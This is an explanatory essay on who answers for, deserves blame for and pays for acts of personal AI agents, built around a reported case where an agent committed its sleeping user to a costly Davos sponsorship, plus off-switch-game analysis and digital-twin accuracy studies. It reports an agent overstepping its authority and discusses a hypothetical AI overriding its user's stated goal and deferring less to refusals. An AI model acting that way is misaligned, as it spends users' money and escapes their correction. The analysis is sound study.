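# Who is responsible when a personal AI acts on what it thinks its user would want

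## Who answers when a personal AI goes beyond what its user said

A personal AI acts for one person, with access to that person's data and accounts. It may read mail, order goods, pay bills or negotiate with strangers. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* reports that Meta's agent Muse quickly became the most downloaded product in Apple's App Store after its release, and warns that such agents may do things their users never explicitly authorised. Some of that is unavoidable. Nobody spells out every step of an errand, and an assistant that needed them to would be of little use, so a personal AI fills the gaps with guesses about what its user wants. When a guess goes wrong, someone has to explain the act, someone may deserve blame for it, and someone ends up paying, but they are not necessarily the same party.

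### The Davos case

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses a March 2026 New York Times story as a test case for tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco technology startup, asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there, and went to sleep. While he slept, the agent wrote to people with links to the forum and agreed with one of them, a businessman from Switzerland, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said that he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

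CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* gives a slightly different account, in which the agent did get him the speaking slot, for $30,000. The difference matters somewhat, because an agent that got the slot did what he asked, though at a price he had not considered, while one that bought a sponsorship bought something else. In both accounts, the agent committed him to a sum he could not afford.

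The agent came from Tasklet, which sells businesses agents for routine tasks. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. That may have happened here, but neither account quotes the request. Lee also called agents "fundamentally hard to trust" and said that Tasklet does not recommend them for shopping.

### The parties

Heyneman is the *user*, the person for whom the AI acts. Tasklet is the *deployer*, the company that builds the assistant on a model and offers it to users. The *developer* is the company that trains the model, and it is unclear which developer's model ran the Davos errand. *Three Kinds of Software Survive*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Lee, presents Anthropic as a supplier to Tasklet, but Tasklet (2026) advertises a choice of models, and neither Yao nor CBS News names the one used. A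 single company can be both deployer and developer.

The developer and deployer are together the *designer*, to the extent that they decide how the AI models its user and when it acts without asking. A joint term is useful because neither usually decides alone whether the AI guesses or asks. Training gives a model some tendency to go ahead when instructions are unclear, and the deployer then chooses what the assistant remembers, which accounts it can reach and which acts need the user's approval. According to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), model developers can best shape an agent's underlying capabilities but see little of how people will use it, while companies further down the chain know more about the use but can do less about the model's basic behaviour.

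Legal texts often use "deployer" differently. IMDA calls a company in Tasklet's position a *system provider* and reserves "deployer" for a business that uses agents for its own purposes. The European Union's AI Act, in IMDA's summary, also counts anyone who uses AI systems professionally as a deployer. Under that definition, Heyneman might himself be the deployer, since he was a founder looking for a stage at a business event. A reader who assumes the word means the same thing in every text could assign a duty to the wrong party.

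### Four levels of extrapolation

*Extrapolation* is acting on an inference about what the user wants rather than on something the user said. It comes in degrees, which an invented continuation of the Davos story can illustrate. Suppose a founder in Heyneman's position tries again the following year, with a personal AI that has access to the founder's mail, calendar and bank statements.

1. **A stated instruction.** The founder tells the AI to write to a named contact at the event and ask for a speaking slot. The AI writes to that contact.
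2. **Unstated means to a stated goal.** The contact does not reply, so the AI finds other people connected to the programme and writes to them. The founder never mentioned them, but writing to such people is an ordinary way of getting a slot.
3. **A predicted preference.** One of them offers a slot for a fee. The AI finds that the founder has paid such fees at earlier conferences, and accepts.
4. **A modelled ideal.** With the slot secured, the AI declines the trip. From years of messages it has inferred that the founder, on reflection, would rather be at home that week.

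A *modelled ideal* is the AI's estimate of what the user would want if better informed and more reflective. It differs from a predicted preference in what makes it correct. The AI's prediction about the fee was correct if the founder would have said yes when asked. Declining the trip could be correct, by the standard the AI applies, even if the founder would have objected.

With each step, the founder has less to check the AI's act against. The instruction itself settles whether the AI wrote to the right person, and the founder can judge the further letters by whether they served the goal. The goal doesn't settle whether to pay the fee, however, because a paid slot and a free one both count as slots. The only evidence for paying is the founder's history, which may mislead, since an employer may have covered those earlier fees or the founder may have come to regret them. At level 4 the act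 goes against the stated goal, and even the founder's protest the next morning does not quite refute the AI's estimate, because the estimate is about what a better-informed founder would want, and that founder can't be asked. Someone, presumably not the founder, had to decide what "better informed" and "more reflective" mean in the software.

The levels measure how much the AI relies on inference, not how dangerous its action is. Wiring a user's savings to a swindler on the user's instruction is level 1, but it does far more harm than turning down an invitation. An action can also be at a high level without long unsupervised operation, because even a single automatic reply can depend on the AI's model of what the user would ideally want.

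Yao treats the sponsorship in the real Davos deal as a means the agent selected towards an objective Heyneman had set, which makes it level 2. Under Yao's proposal, a court would search the interaction log (the record of prompts, messages and tool calls) for a chain of steps connecting the user's objective to the harmful act. If the chain is there, the act is an agent-selected means, even if it was unauthorised. If the agent instead pursued a new aim that it never put to the user, Yao classes the act as "autonomous drift". The Davos deal would also contain a level-3 prediction if the agent accepted the price because something in its instructions or data suggested that Heyneman would pay, but the published accounts don't establish whether this happened.

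Yao's test separates choosing the means to a user's aim from substituting a different aim. It doesn't clearly cover an aim substituted on the user's behalf, as in the declined trip. The AI replaced the founder's aim without asking, so the refusal looks like drift, but it refused only to serve the founder.

### Answering, deserving blame and paying

Calling someone responsible may mean only that they caused the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but they may not be to blame for it. Heyneman's request helped cause the sponsorship deal in the same way, which by itself does little to settle whether Heyneman is to blame.

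Moral responsibility has divisions of its own. The philosopher Gary Watson separated two kinds in the 1990s, and Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued for three:

- *Attributability* concerns character. Shoemaker's example is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her care reflects on who she is, even if she has no reasons to offer for it.
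- *Answerability* concerns judgement. To be answerable is to be open to assessment for the reasons one took to justify what one did.
- *Accountability* concerns regard for other people. To be accountable is to be open to sanction, which may be no more than resentment expressed aloud, for flouting the demands that a relationship rests on.

Shoemaker uses two stories about a married couple to distinguish answerability from accountability. In the first, George gives Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, missing all her hints, until she gives up in disappointment. In the second, he has several affairs and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker holds that George is answerable for the flowers and accountable for the affairs.

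Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply with the same main title, denies that there are three kinds of responsibility. If Martha lost her temper over the flowers, George would have done nothing different, so her anger could hardly change the kind of responsibility he bears. The affairs are simply a worse failing. Smith holds that all moral responsibility is answerability, meaning that people are responsible for whatever others could intelligibly ask them to justify. This includes their conduct and most of their attitudes, but not their height. The dispute remains open. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, lists current theories with one, two and three kinds of responsibility, and regards the whole field as fractured.

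Responsibility for a personal AI can be divided before anyone is found to be at fault. Both philosophers accept that a person can owe an explanation before anyone has shown that the person did wrong, and this part of the distinction matters most here. *Answerability* here means being open to a fair demand for the reasons behind an act or a design choice. *Blameworthiness* means deserving blame. It is close to Shoemaker's accountability, and most accounts make it depend on control over the act and knowledge of what one was doing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses the knowledge requirement at length. Smith and others reject the control requirement, so this definition is common but not neutral. *Liability* is a legal duty to bear or make good a loss, with or without fault, and falls outside Shoemaker's scheme.

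Attributability plays a smaller part, but it helps show that an act can fit a user's character without expressing it. A close fit therefore doesn't make an accurate level-3 or level-4 act the user's own, though a designer might argue that it does. In the same way, a forger who signs a cheque that the account holder would gladly have signed is still the one who signed it.

Shoemaker and Smith write about individual people, so applying their ideas to a company extends them. A company has no judgement of its own in their sense, and asking Tasklet for its reasons means asking the people who made its design decisions for theirs. The AI is even less suited to answer for what it did. IMDA's paper states that agents are neither human nor legal persons and that no one can meaningfully hold them accountable. A log may show each step that led to the sponsorship, but it doesn't provide an apology or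 a commitment to do better.

In the Davos case, then, more than one party can be asked for reasons. It is fair to ask Heyneman why he left an agent to negotiate overnight, but not why he bought a sponsorship, since he was asleep and had no reasons for it. The question for Tasklet is why the agent could agree to a large payment without waiting for him to wake up. Lee's remark about conflicting instructions may be the start of an answer, but it raises the question of why an agent that meets a conflict does not stop and ask. Whoever trained the model may have part of the answer to that.

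Blame is harder to place. Heyneman controlled the delegation, but if he had no reason to expect a five-figure commitment, he lacked the relevant knowledge. Tasklet's staff controlled what the agent could do and presumably knew nothing of this deal until it was done, though they may well have known the general risk. Lee's remark about trust suggests they did, but he made it after the event, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how specific such knowledge has to be. Yao observes that a user cannot predict the path an agent will take and a developer cannot predict which error a model will make. If nobody had both the control and the knowledge that blame requires, the case leaves a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which blame seems appropriate though no person deserves it.

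Heyneman paid nearly 4,000 euros, so at least part of the cost fell on the person who had decided least about the sponsorship. His payment does not show that he owed anything under the deal. That depends on whether the agent had authority to bind him. On Yao's analysis, the developer, the tool provider or the deployer may be liable if the system let an agent agree to payments with no spending cap or confirmation step, while a user who knowingly gave it blanket power to contract may have to bear a share. Terms of service can shift responsibility to the user. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning whatever its services do on their behalf. A party that did nothing wrong can also bear the loss. CBS News reported that American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by the errors of certain AI agents, in which case the card issuer pays.

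These problems all come from an act at level 2, or perhaps level 3. A founder who tells an AI to write to a named contact has reasons for the letter, but has none for the trip the AI declined, because any reasons for that lie in how the designer built the model of the founder's ideals. Even so, responsibility need not pass entirely from user to designer as the level rises. The founder may have switched on the setting that allowed the refusal, with a fair idea of the risk, and Yao would count that informed choice against the user. Answerability might also move to the designer while the user still pays, as the user did in part in Davos. Each party's share of explanation, blame and payment therefore has to be examined separately as a personal AI moves from following its user's words towards following a model of its user's ideals.

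## How the AI moves from instructions to a model of the user's ideals

Before an AI can decline a trip on a founder's behalf, it has to use messages and receipts to estimate what the founder would want on reflection. It collects data about the user, infers preferences from it, corrects those preferences towards an ideal, and then acts or asks the user. A product may do all of this in one language model, without a separate component for each step, but somebody has still made the choices that each step involves.

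### Collecting the data

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) separates explicit signals, such as stated preferences, uploaded documents and ratings, from implicit inferences, which draw on conversational cues or the way a user writes prompts. A founder sends an explicit signal by telling the AI never to pay for a speaking slot. If the AI only has a record that the founder paid for slots at earlier conferences, it may infer a preference for paying. Giving explicit signals makes the user think about what to say, but the AI can make implicit inferences without the user's attention. Kirk and colleagues expect more profiling and loss of privacy from implicit inference, and they do not claim that personalisation leads to outcomes the user would endorse on reflection.

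Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers meant to help people live better by their own standards, and proposes combining questionnaires and interviews with search histories, purchases and readings from wearable devices. Users' answers can mislead the adviser if they lie or know themselves poorly. The recorded data avoid that problem, but they leave out much of what matters to a person and are hard to interpret.

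The user supplies this material, often without meaning to. The designer decides which accounts the AI reads, how far back it goes and in what form the model receives the data. Even the form affects accuracy. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built models of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, using 60 combinations of language model, amount of data, data format and reasoning mode. When they used all the available data, each of the three language models they tried was more accurate with the raw record of a person's past answers than with a narrative summary of that person. A user would have no way of noticing that a designer had picked the summary to save money.

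### Inferring preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning, one well-studied method, infers what people value from what they do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a robot that takes orders from a human. Every available action has a list of features, and the human's preferences are weights, one for each feature. The value of an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Only the human knows the weights, so the robot estimates them from the orders it has received. For the founder, the features might be price, size of audience and hours of travel. If the founder keeps accepting expensive slots in front of large audiences, the estimated weight on audience rises relative to the weight on price.

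The user gives the orders, but the designer chooses the list of features and the assumption about how well orders express preferences. In this model the human is "noisily rational", meaning that the probability of giving an order is proportional to exp(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the value of the ordered action to the human and β measures how error-prone the human is. The human almost always gives the best order when β is near zero, and orders become practically random as β grows very large. If the designer sets β higher, the AI treats more of the founder's past conduct as mistakes.

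Milli and colleagues show that a robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate (the weights that make the observed orders most probable) chooses the same actions whatever β the designer assumed, although the theoretically optimal robot's actions do depend on β. A missing feature is more serious than a wrong β. If the designer left out a feature for time at home, the AI has to attribute the founder's refusals to price, audience, travel or error. In simulations with ten features, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with unnecessary features still did better than the obedient robot, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

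An assistant built on a language model starts with general expectations about people, which it acquired in training. It then uses the user's data to adjust those expectations partly to fit the individual. The user has no part in setting the initial expectations.

### Correcting towards an ideal

So far the AI has been estimating what the user actually wants. To model the user's ideals, it has to change that estimate by removing mistakes, adding information or giving long-term aims more weight.

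With any β above zero, the assistant is already removing mistakes, because it treats some orders as slips. Milli and colleagues give a good argument for this. They prove that when the human is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on the best estimate of the human's preferences does better on average than one that carries out every order, provided its model is right. If the founder types 24,000 and means 2,400, an assistant that pays the typed sum does not help the founder. But if the founder means to pay a fee out of vanity, whether to correct it depends on a view about what the founder ought to care about, and the founder may never have expressed one.

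The designer still influences the result when the AI adds information, though this looks more neutral. The AI might estimate what the founder would choose on learning that most sponsors got no useful meetings out of the event. If the AI has the founder's preferences right, they determine how much that fact matters. But a fully informed founder would also know how tedious the dinners are, and the designer influences whether the AI includes such facts and when it stops adding them.

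Lang makes the most definite proposal about long-term aims. The adviser keeps two models, a "digital duplicate" of the user as they are now and a projection of the "aspirational self", the person the user wishes to be. It then gives whatever advice it predicts will best narrow the gap between them. For example, a user who eats meat but wishes to be a strict vegetarian might ask whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser would recommend declining. The aspirational self must also include the user's wishes about pace and method, since someone who hopes to lose twenty pounds seldom hopes to do it in a month by any means.

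The aspirations come from the user, to the extent that the user has any. Lang accepts that they may be incomplete, romanticised or contradictory. The designer then has to decide how the AI fills the gaps and which of two conflicting aspirations it follows.

### Acting or asking

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse the last step as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an act whose value to the human, *U*, it does not know for certain. It can act at once, propose the act and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. A human who knows their own mind allows the act if *U* is positive and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, as long as it costs nothing. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is

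Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

The first term is the expected benefit that asking saves when the robot would otherwise have done nothing, and the second is the expected harm that asking prevents when it would otherwise have acted.

Suppose that accepting a paid slot is worth +10 to the founder if wanted and −50 if not. If the AI is 90% confident that the founder wants the slot, the expected value of acting is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The expected value of asking is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the founder would stop an unwanted deal. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.4 and asking 9.9, so the advantage of asking shrinks from 5 to 0.5. But questions interrupt people, and the slot may go to somebody else in the meantime. If these drawbacks reduce the value of asking by 1, the AI asks at 90% confidence and acts at 99%. It stops asking once its confidence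 passes 98%, where the expected harm from an unwanted deal, 50 × 0.02, equals the value lost by asking.

That is sensible if the AI really is right 99 times in 100. If its true accuracy is still 90%, acting yields 4 on average, while asking would have yielded 8.

| AI's confidence | True accuracy | Value of acting | Value of asking, less its cost | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 4 | 8 | Asks |
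| 99% | 99% | 9.4 | 8.9 | Acts |
| 99% | 90% | 4 | 8 | Acts |

An overconfident AI makes no more wrong guesses than before, but it skips the question that would have caught them.

Besides confidence, the calculation uses the burden of a question and the loss from an unwanted deal. If the designer sets the burden of a question at 6, the AI acts even at 90% confidence, because the expected value is 4 for acting and 3 for asking. If an unwanted deal would mean a loss of 500 for the founder instead of 50, the AI asks even at 99%. The founder knows best how much a bad commitment would hurt, but the AI has to use a default unless the founder has told it. A deployer can also require approval for some acts regardless of confidence.

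The calculation assumes that the founder answers correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a large red off switch. Adults make mistakes too, and if the founder gives the wrong answer one time in ten, even a free question is worth only 8.86 at 99% confidence, less than the 9.4 from acting. At 90% confidence, the question is still worth more than acting, 7.6 against 4. A designer who models users as careless therefore gets an AI that consults them less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result, that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

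Making the AI permanently unsure would be a poor remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who knows from market research how customers' preferences vary and builds a robot to serve a customer it has never met. The robot is most useful when it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty makes it more deferential and less useful, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of options it has.

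In the model used by Milli and colleagues, the robot also obeys less as it learns the human's preferences, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. This is an improvement if the robot's model is correct, but if the model lacks important features, they write, "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret". As a safeguard, they have the robot obey every order during a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulations, and check whether it would have followed each order had that been the first it received. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features would nearly always have done so. A robot that fails the check therefore probably lacks features that the human cares about, and it continues to obey.

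Language-model assistants do not normally make such calculations before each act. Whether they ask the user first depends on their training and the deployer's settings. The trade-off is still the same, and a designer who reduces the number of interruptions has in effect decided how sure the assistant must be to act without asking.

### How accurate the models are

The 90% in the example was an assumption. The closest evidence comes from studies of "digital twins", in which researchers give a language model information about a real person and ask it to answer as that person would. These studies test answers to surveys and experiments, not errands carried out on someone's accounts.

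Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 preregistered studies with 1,784 people, each of whom had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers gave those answers to a language model to create a "digital twin" of each person, put new questions to both the people and their twins, and compared the replies on 164 outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. This score measures how close a twin's answer was to the person's, not how often the two matched. For example, a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and one given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746.

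With the full data, the twins better captured how people differ from one another, but the correlation between their answers and people's was still weak, averaging 0.20 against 0.145 with demographics alone. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the uninformed model's answers than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

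A twin can score well by predicting what most people would say. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared models' predictions with the average human answer to each question on four public datasets. The average was the better predictor in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In one dataset, participants had answered the same questions twice, which let the researchers separate lasting differences between people from noise. Some of those differences are general, as when one person gives higher answers than others to most questions. Far more are specific to a person and a question, as when a founder accepts most invitations but hates travelling in January. The model recovered about a third of the general differences and about a tenth of the specific ones, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the specific ones. Level 3 depends heavily on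 such specifics. An AI that asked the founder once about paid slots and remembered the answer would probably do better than one that inferred it from a detailed profile.

Other studies have had better results. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys and economic games. In the 2026 revision, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, simulations given only demographic data matched 60.4% of a person's answers to a standard social survey, only slightly more than the 59.3% matched by always choosing the most common answer. Simulations given the interview and other survey answers matched 72.8%. Two weeks later, the participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann reached a correlation of 0.59 on 183 questions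 they had held back, about three times the average in the Funhouse Mirrors studies. Their questions came from the same household survey as the data about each person, which probably made them easier to predict than questions from new experiments.

So the models can learn something about individuals, at least when the question resembles the information they already have. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, reports clear individual prediction only for certain models and traits, and warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model can predict individuals. For an assistant that spends money, the economic games in the work by Park and colleagues are more worrying. The games had real stakes, and the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of what people did in them. The average error was 0.29 with the full data and 0.27 with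 demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeated choices.

People are not especially good at this either. When patients can no longer decide about their treatment, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually someone close to the patient, to choose as the patient would have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes such surrogates as often inaccurate. It defends a proposal to train a language model on the patient's own data, and reports that two critics of the proposal, Starke and Jox, have since built a similar prototype. The prototype reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, which its developers called on a par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. That would put the surrogates at around 70% or lower. This figure is not comparable with the twins' scores, which measure different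 things. But it means an AI might guess badly and still do no worse than a relative, though a relative is unlikely to be guessing for thousands of people at once.

### Checking a prediction and checking an ideal

At level 3, the designer can usually check the AI's prediction against a fact. If the AI predicted that the founder would pay for a slot, the designer can ask the founder, or watch what the founder does when the next offer comes in. People's answers vary from week to week, so no model will always be right, but over many predictions the designer can compare the AI's confidence with how often it was right and correct any overconfidence.

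In medicine, a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would want is hard to check. Earp and colleagues point out that the patient cannot confirm it and may have left no record of their wishes. The patient may die without ever confirming it, or may recover but have changed through the illness. Earp and colleagues therefore propose giving hypothetical treatment choices to people who still have capacity and comparing their answers with the predictions.

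That method would work for the founder's level-3 preferences, but it fails for the declined trip, where the founder's protest doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. A model that corrects the user's mistakes should sometimes differ from the user's own view, but so would a bad model. Perfect agreement wouldn't be reassuring either, since it might mean that the AI had corrected nothing.

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that researchers could rarely verify exactly what a person would have said in a given situation, even when the AI is meant to copy that person as they are now. They suggest a looser test, in which the person judges whether they could plausibly have said the output and would endorse it. The refusal fails that test when the founder judges it the next morning, though the designer can reply that a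 wiser founder would have endorsed it.

Some parts of the correction are easier to check than others. If the AI declined the trip because it clashed with a child's birthday that the founder had forgotten, somebody can mention the birthday and see what the founder says. The relative weight of career and home is harder to check because no single fact settles it. If the founder agrees with the AI after a month of its messages about family life, the AI may have changed the founder's mind instead of anticipating it.

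Ordinary prediction errors can also be mistaken for a model of the user's ideals. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins gave more rational answers than the people they represented, and that these answers tended to reflect facts those people did not know. The answers were also more favourable to technology, with greater acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less objection to targeted advertising. All of these differences are errors if the twin is supposed to predict what the person would say. A designer who claimed that the same answers represented the person's ideals could present the extra rationality as the removal of mistakes and the more favourable view of technology as the result of better information.

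Modelling the user's ideals also gives an AI less reason to ask the user before acting. In the off-switch game, the robot waits because the human's refusal is evidence that the act is bad. An AI that attributes the founder's refusal to weakness of will discards that evidence, so it has less reason to defer to the founder, much as the car has little reason to obey the toddler.

### Anchoring the ideal in the user's values

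The obvious safeguard is to tie the ideal to the user's present values, so that the AI corrects only how the user pursues them. But those values change over time, which creates what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An AI can "drop anchor" and preserve the user's original values, or "chase the horizon" and follow the user's current ones. Dropping anchor would hold people to ambitions they have outgrown, while chasing the horizon would let them abandon any ambition when it became inconvenient, which is when they might most want to be held to it.

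Suppose the lapsed vegetarian tells the adviser that its model of their ideals is wrong. Lang sees three possible explanations. The model may have been inaccurate from the start, the user's values may have changed, or the user may still hold the old values and be making excuses. Saying "I never cared about that" suggests an inaccurate model, while "I no longer care" suggests a change, but a user who is making excuses can say either and may believe it.

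Lang starts from the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of people whose desires directly conflict. Such a person has a dominant outlook, which they endorse after deliberation, and a subordinate one, which sometimes moves them to act anyway. Lang would have the AI support the dominant outlook by default but leave it open to challenge, since the subordinate outlook may be the beginning of a better one. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his considered judgement would have told him to turn Jim in.

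The AI and the user would then settle disagreements by what Lang calls co-reasoning, in which each can ask the other for reasons. An abrupt and poorly explained change of values needs a stronger justification than a small one, and the AI can press the user on it but not coerce them. This is a reasonable way to run a conversation, but Lang is writing about advisers, and a personal AI that declines an invitation overnight has acted before the conversation starts. To reason with the founder first, it would have to ask, and it skipped asking because it was confident.

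Even a patient adviser needs a theory of how values change to distinguish a real change in values from an excuse. Lang considers letting users supply that theory but finds the idea self-defeating. If a user revised the rule the AI uses to accept revisions, the AI would have to approve the new rule under the old one, and doing so would end the old rule's authority, on which the approval depended. Lang adds that most users have no considered theory of how values change, so the AI will use its designer's.

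## The responsibility-gap argument and its critics

In the Davos case, it was hard to find anyone with both the control and the knowledge that blame seems to require. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would make such cases common, and he named this problem the "responsibility gap". He wrote about lifts, robot dogs and Mars rovers, but most of his argument also applies to a personal AI.

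### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what a machine will do in normal use, and an operator who follows it takes over control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If someone burns the house down with an ordinary candle, the fault is theirs, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the manufacturer's. A machine that learns while in use can have no such manual, because it changes the rules it acts on. The argument then runs as follows:

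1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose otherwise.
2. The maker of a machine that learns in use cannot predict or control its particular later acts.
3. The operator cannot predict or control them either.
4. The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.
5. So when such an act does harm, there may be nobody whom others can fairly blame for it.

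One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but not that the lift will never strand anyone while it learns, because a machine that learns by trial has to make errors. Matthias therefore rejects statistics as an answer, since knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not establish who is responsible for this one. The operator is in no better position, since people use such machines where a human supervisor would be too slow, too ignorant or too expensive.

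The argument can still apply to the many assistants that run on a language model whose training has finished. The founder's assistant, for example, acts on mail, receipts and stored memories that it collected after its makers had done their work. In Matthias's Mars example, the programmer escapes blame for much the same reason, because the rover fell into a hole after relying on terrain images it had stored since landing. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) finds a responsibility gap in how language models work in general. Engineers can describe a model's tendencies but can't easily explain why it produced a particular word, and no developer, provider or user controls a specific output. Each of them can point to the system's complexity to play down their own share of the responsibility.

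### Sparrow's killer robots

Matthias said little about whether the machine itself could take the blame. Sparrow (2007) takes up that question in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows they want to surrender but attacks for some reason of its own, perhaps the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow argues that its programmers are not to blame if they took care and warned the buyers, because a system that makes its own choices will make some they did not predict. He compares them to the parents of children who have left home.

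Sparrow thinks a commanding officer can be responsible for an autonomous weapon if "autonomous" only means unpredictable, just as officers are responsible when artillery shells land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks blaming the officer is unfair. He argues that the machine can't be blamed either, because blame implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move others to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that using the weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths. Matthias, by contrast, thought society would never give up its learning machines.

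Sparrow also doubts that giving a human the final decision solves the problem. A pilot may decide whether to fire but rely on an AI's display of which aircraft are hostile. A user who approves a payment after reading the assistant's summary of the deal is in the same position. The user controls the payment but knows only what the summary contains.

Most recent work on language models agrees that they are unfit for blame. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, and that a model generating text by predicting one token after another is not such an agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and concludes that humans always remain accountable, so an AI that exceeds its limits only reveals "a human design failure". But to close the responsibility gap, one must also show that some person met the conditions for blame.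 A storm is not an agent either, and there may be nobody to blame for the damage it does.

### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash. People still blame the driver, because the driver had control over the earlier decision to drink. Philosophers call this tracing. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook from Cambridge University Press, applies the idea to AI using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could do nothing at the time but had chosen to drive knowing the risk. The chapter treats the owner of a self-driving car the same way. Owners know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can happen, even though they cannot know which one will.

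This is a good reply to Matthias, because we blame drunk drivers for hitting someone without requiring that they could foresee hitting that particular person. He also seems to dismiss statistics too quickly, since a machine's known error rate helps determine whether relying on it is reasonable or reckless.

Tracing can assign responsibility too widely, though. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, point out that a traveller who knows that muggings happen is not responsible for being mugged. They are criticising the related view that anyone who knowingly takes a chance on an autonomous machine is responsible for the result, but the objection also applies to tracing. The driver with epilepsy, unlike the traveller, exposed other people to an unreasonable risk. If a doctor had cleared the driver after ten years without a seizure, the crash would look much more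 like an accident. Tracing therefore works when the earlier decision was itself a fault, and it justifies blame only for the kind of harm that made the decision a fault.

The same condition explains why the handbook chapter and Sparrow can draw opposite conclusions from the example of child soldiers. The chapter assumes that an officer who arms a child is responsible when the child kills civilians, and asks why users of autonomous AI should be any different. One answer is that arming a child is already a grave wrong, unlike letting an assistant arrange meetings.

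Matthias noted in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but called this "a different point". It is hardly different if the lift then strands someone in the way the warning should have described. The handbook chapter concedes that there may be a gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The remaining dispute is therefore fairly small, and concerns unexpected kinds of harm that follow from decisions that were reasonable when people made them.

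According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would treat such harms as accidents if the machine's overall risk is tolerable. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is no less blameworthy when they do commit a wrong. But an employee can commit a wrong, and an AI may not be able to. If it can't, its good record bears on whether the user was right to trust it.

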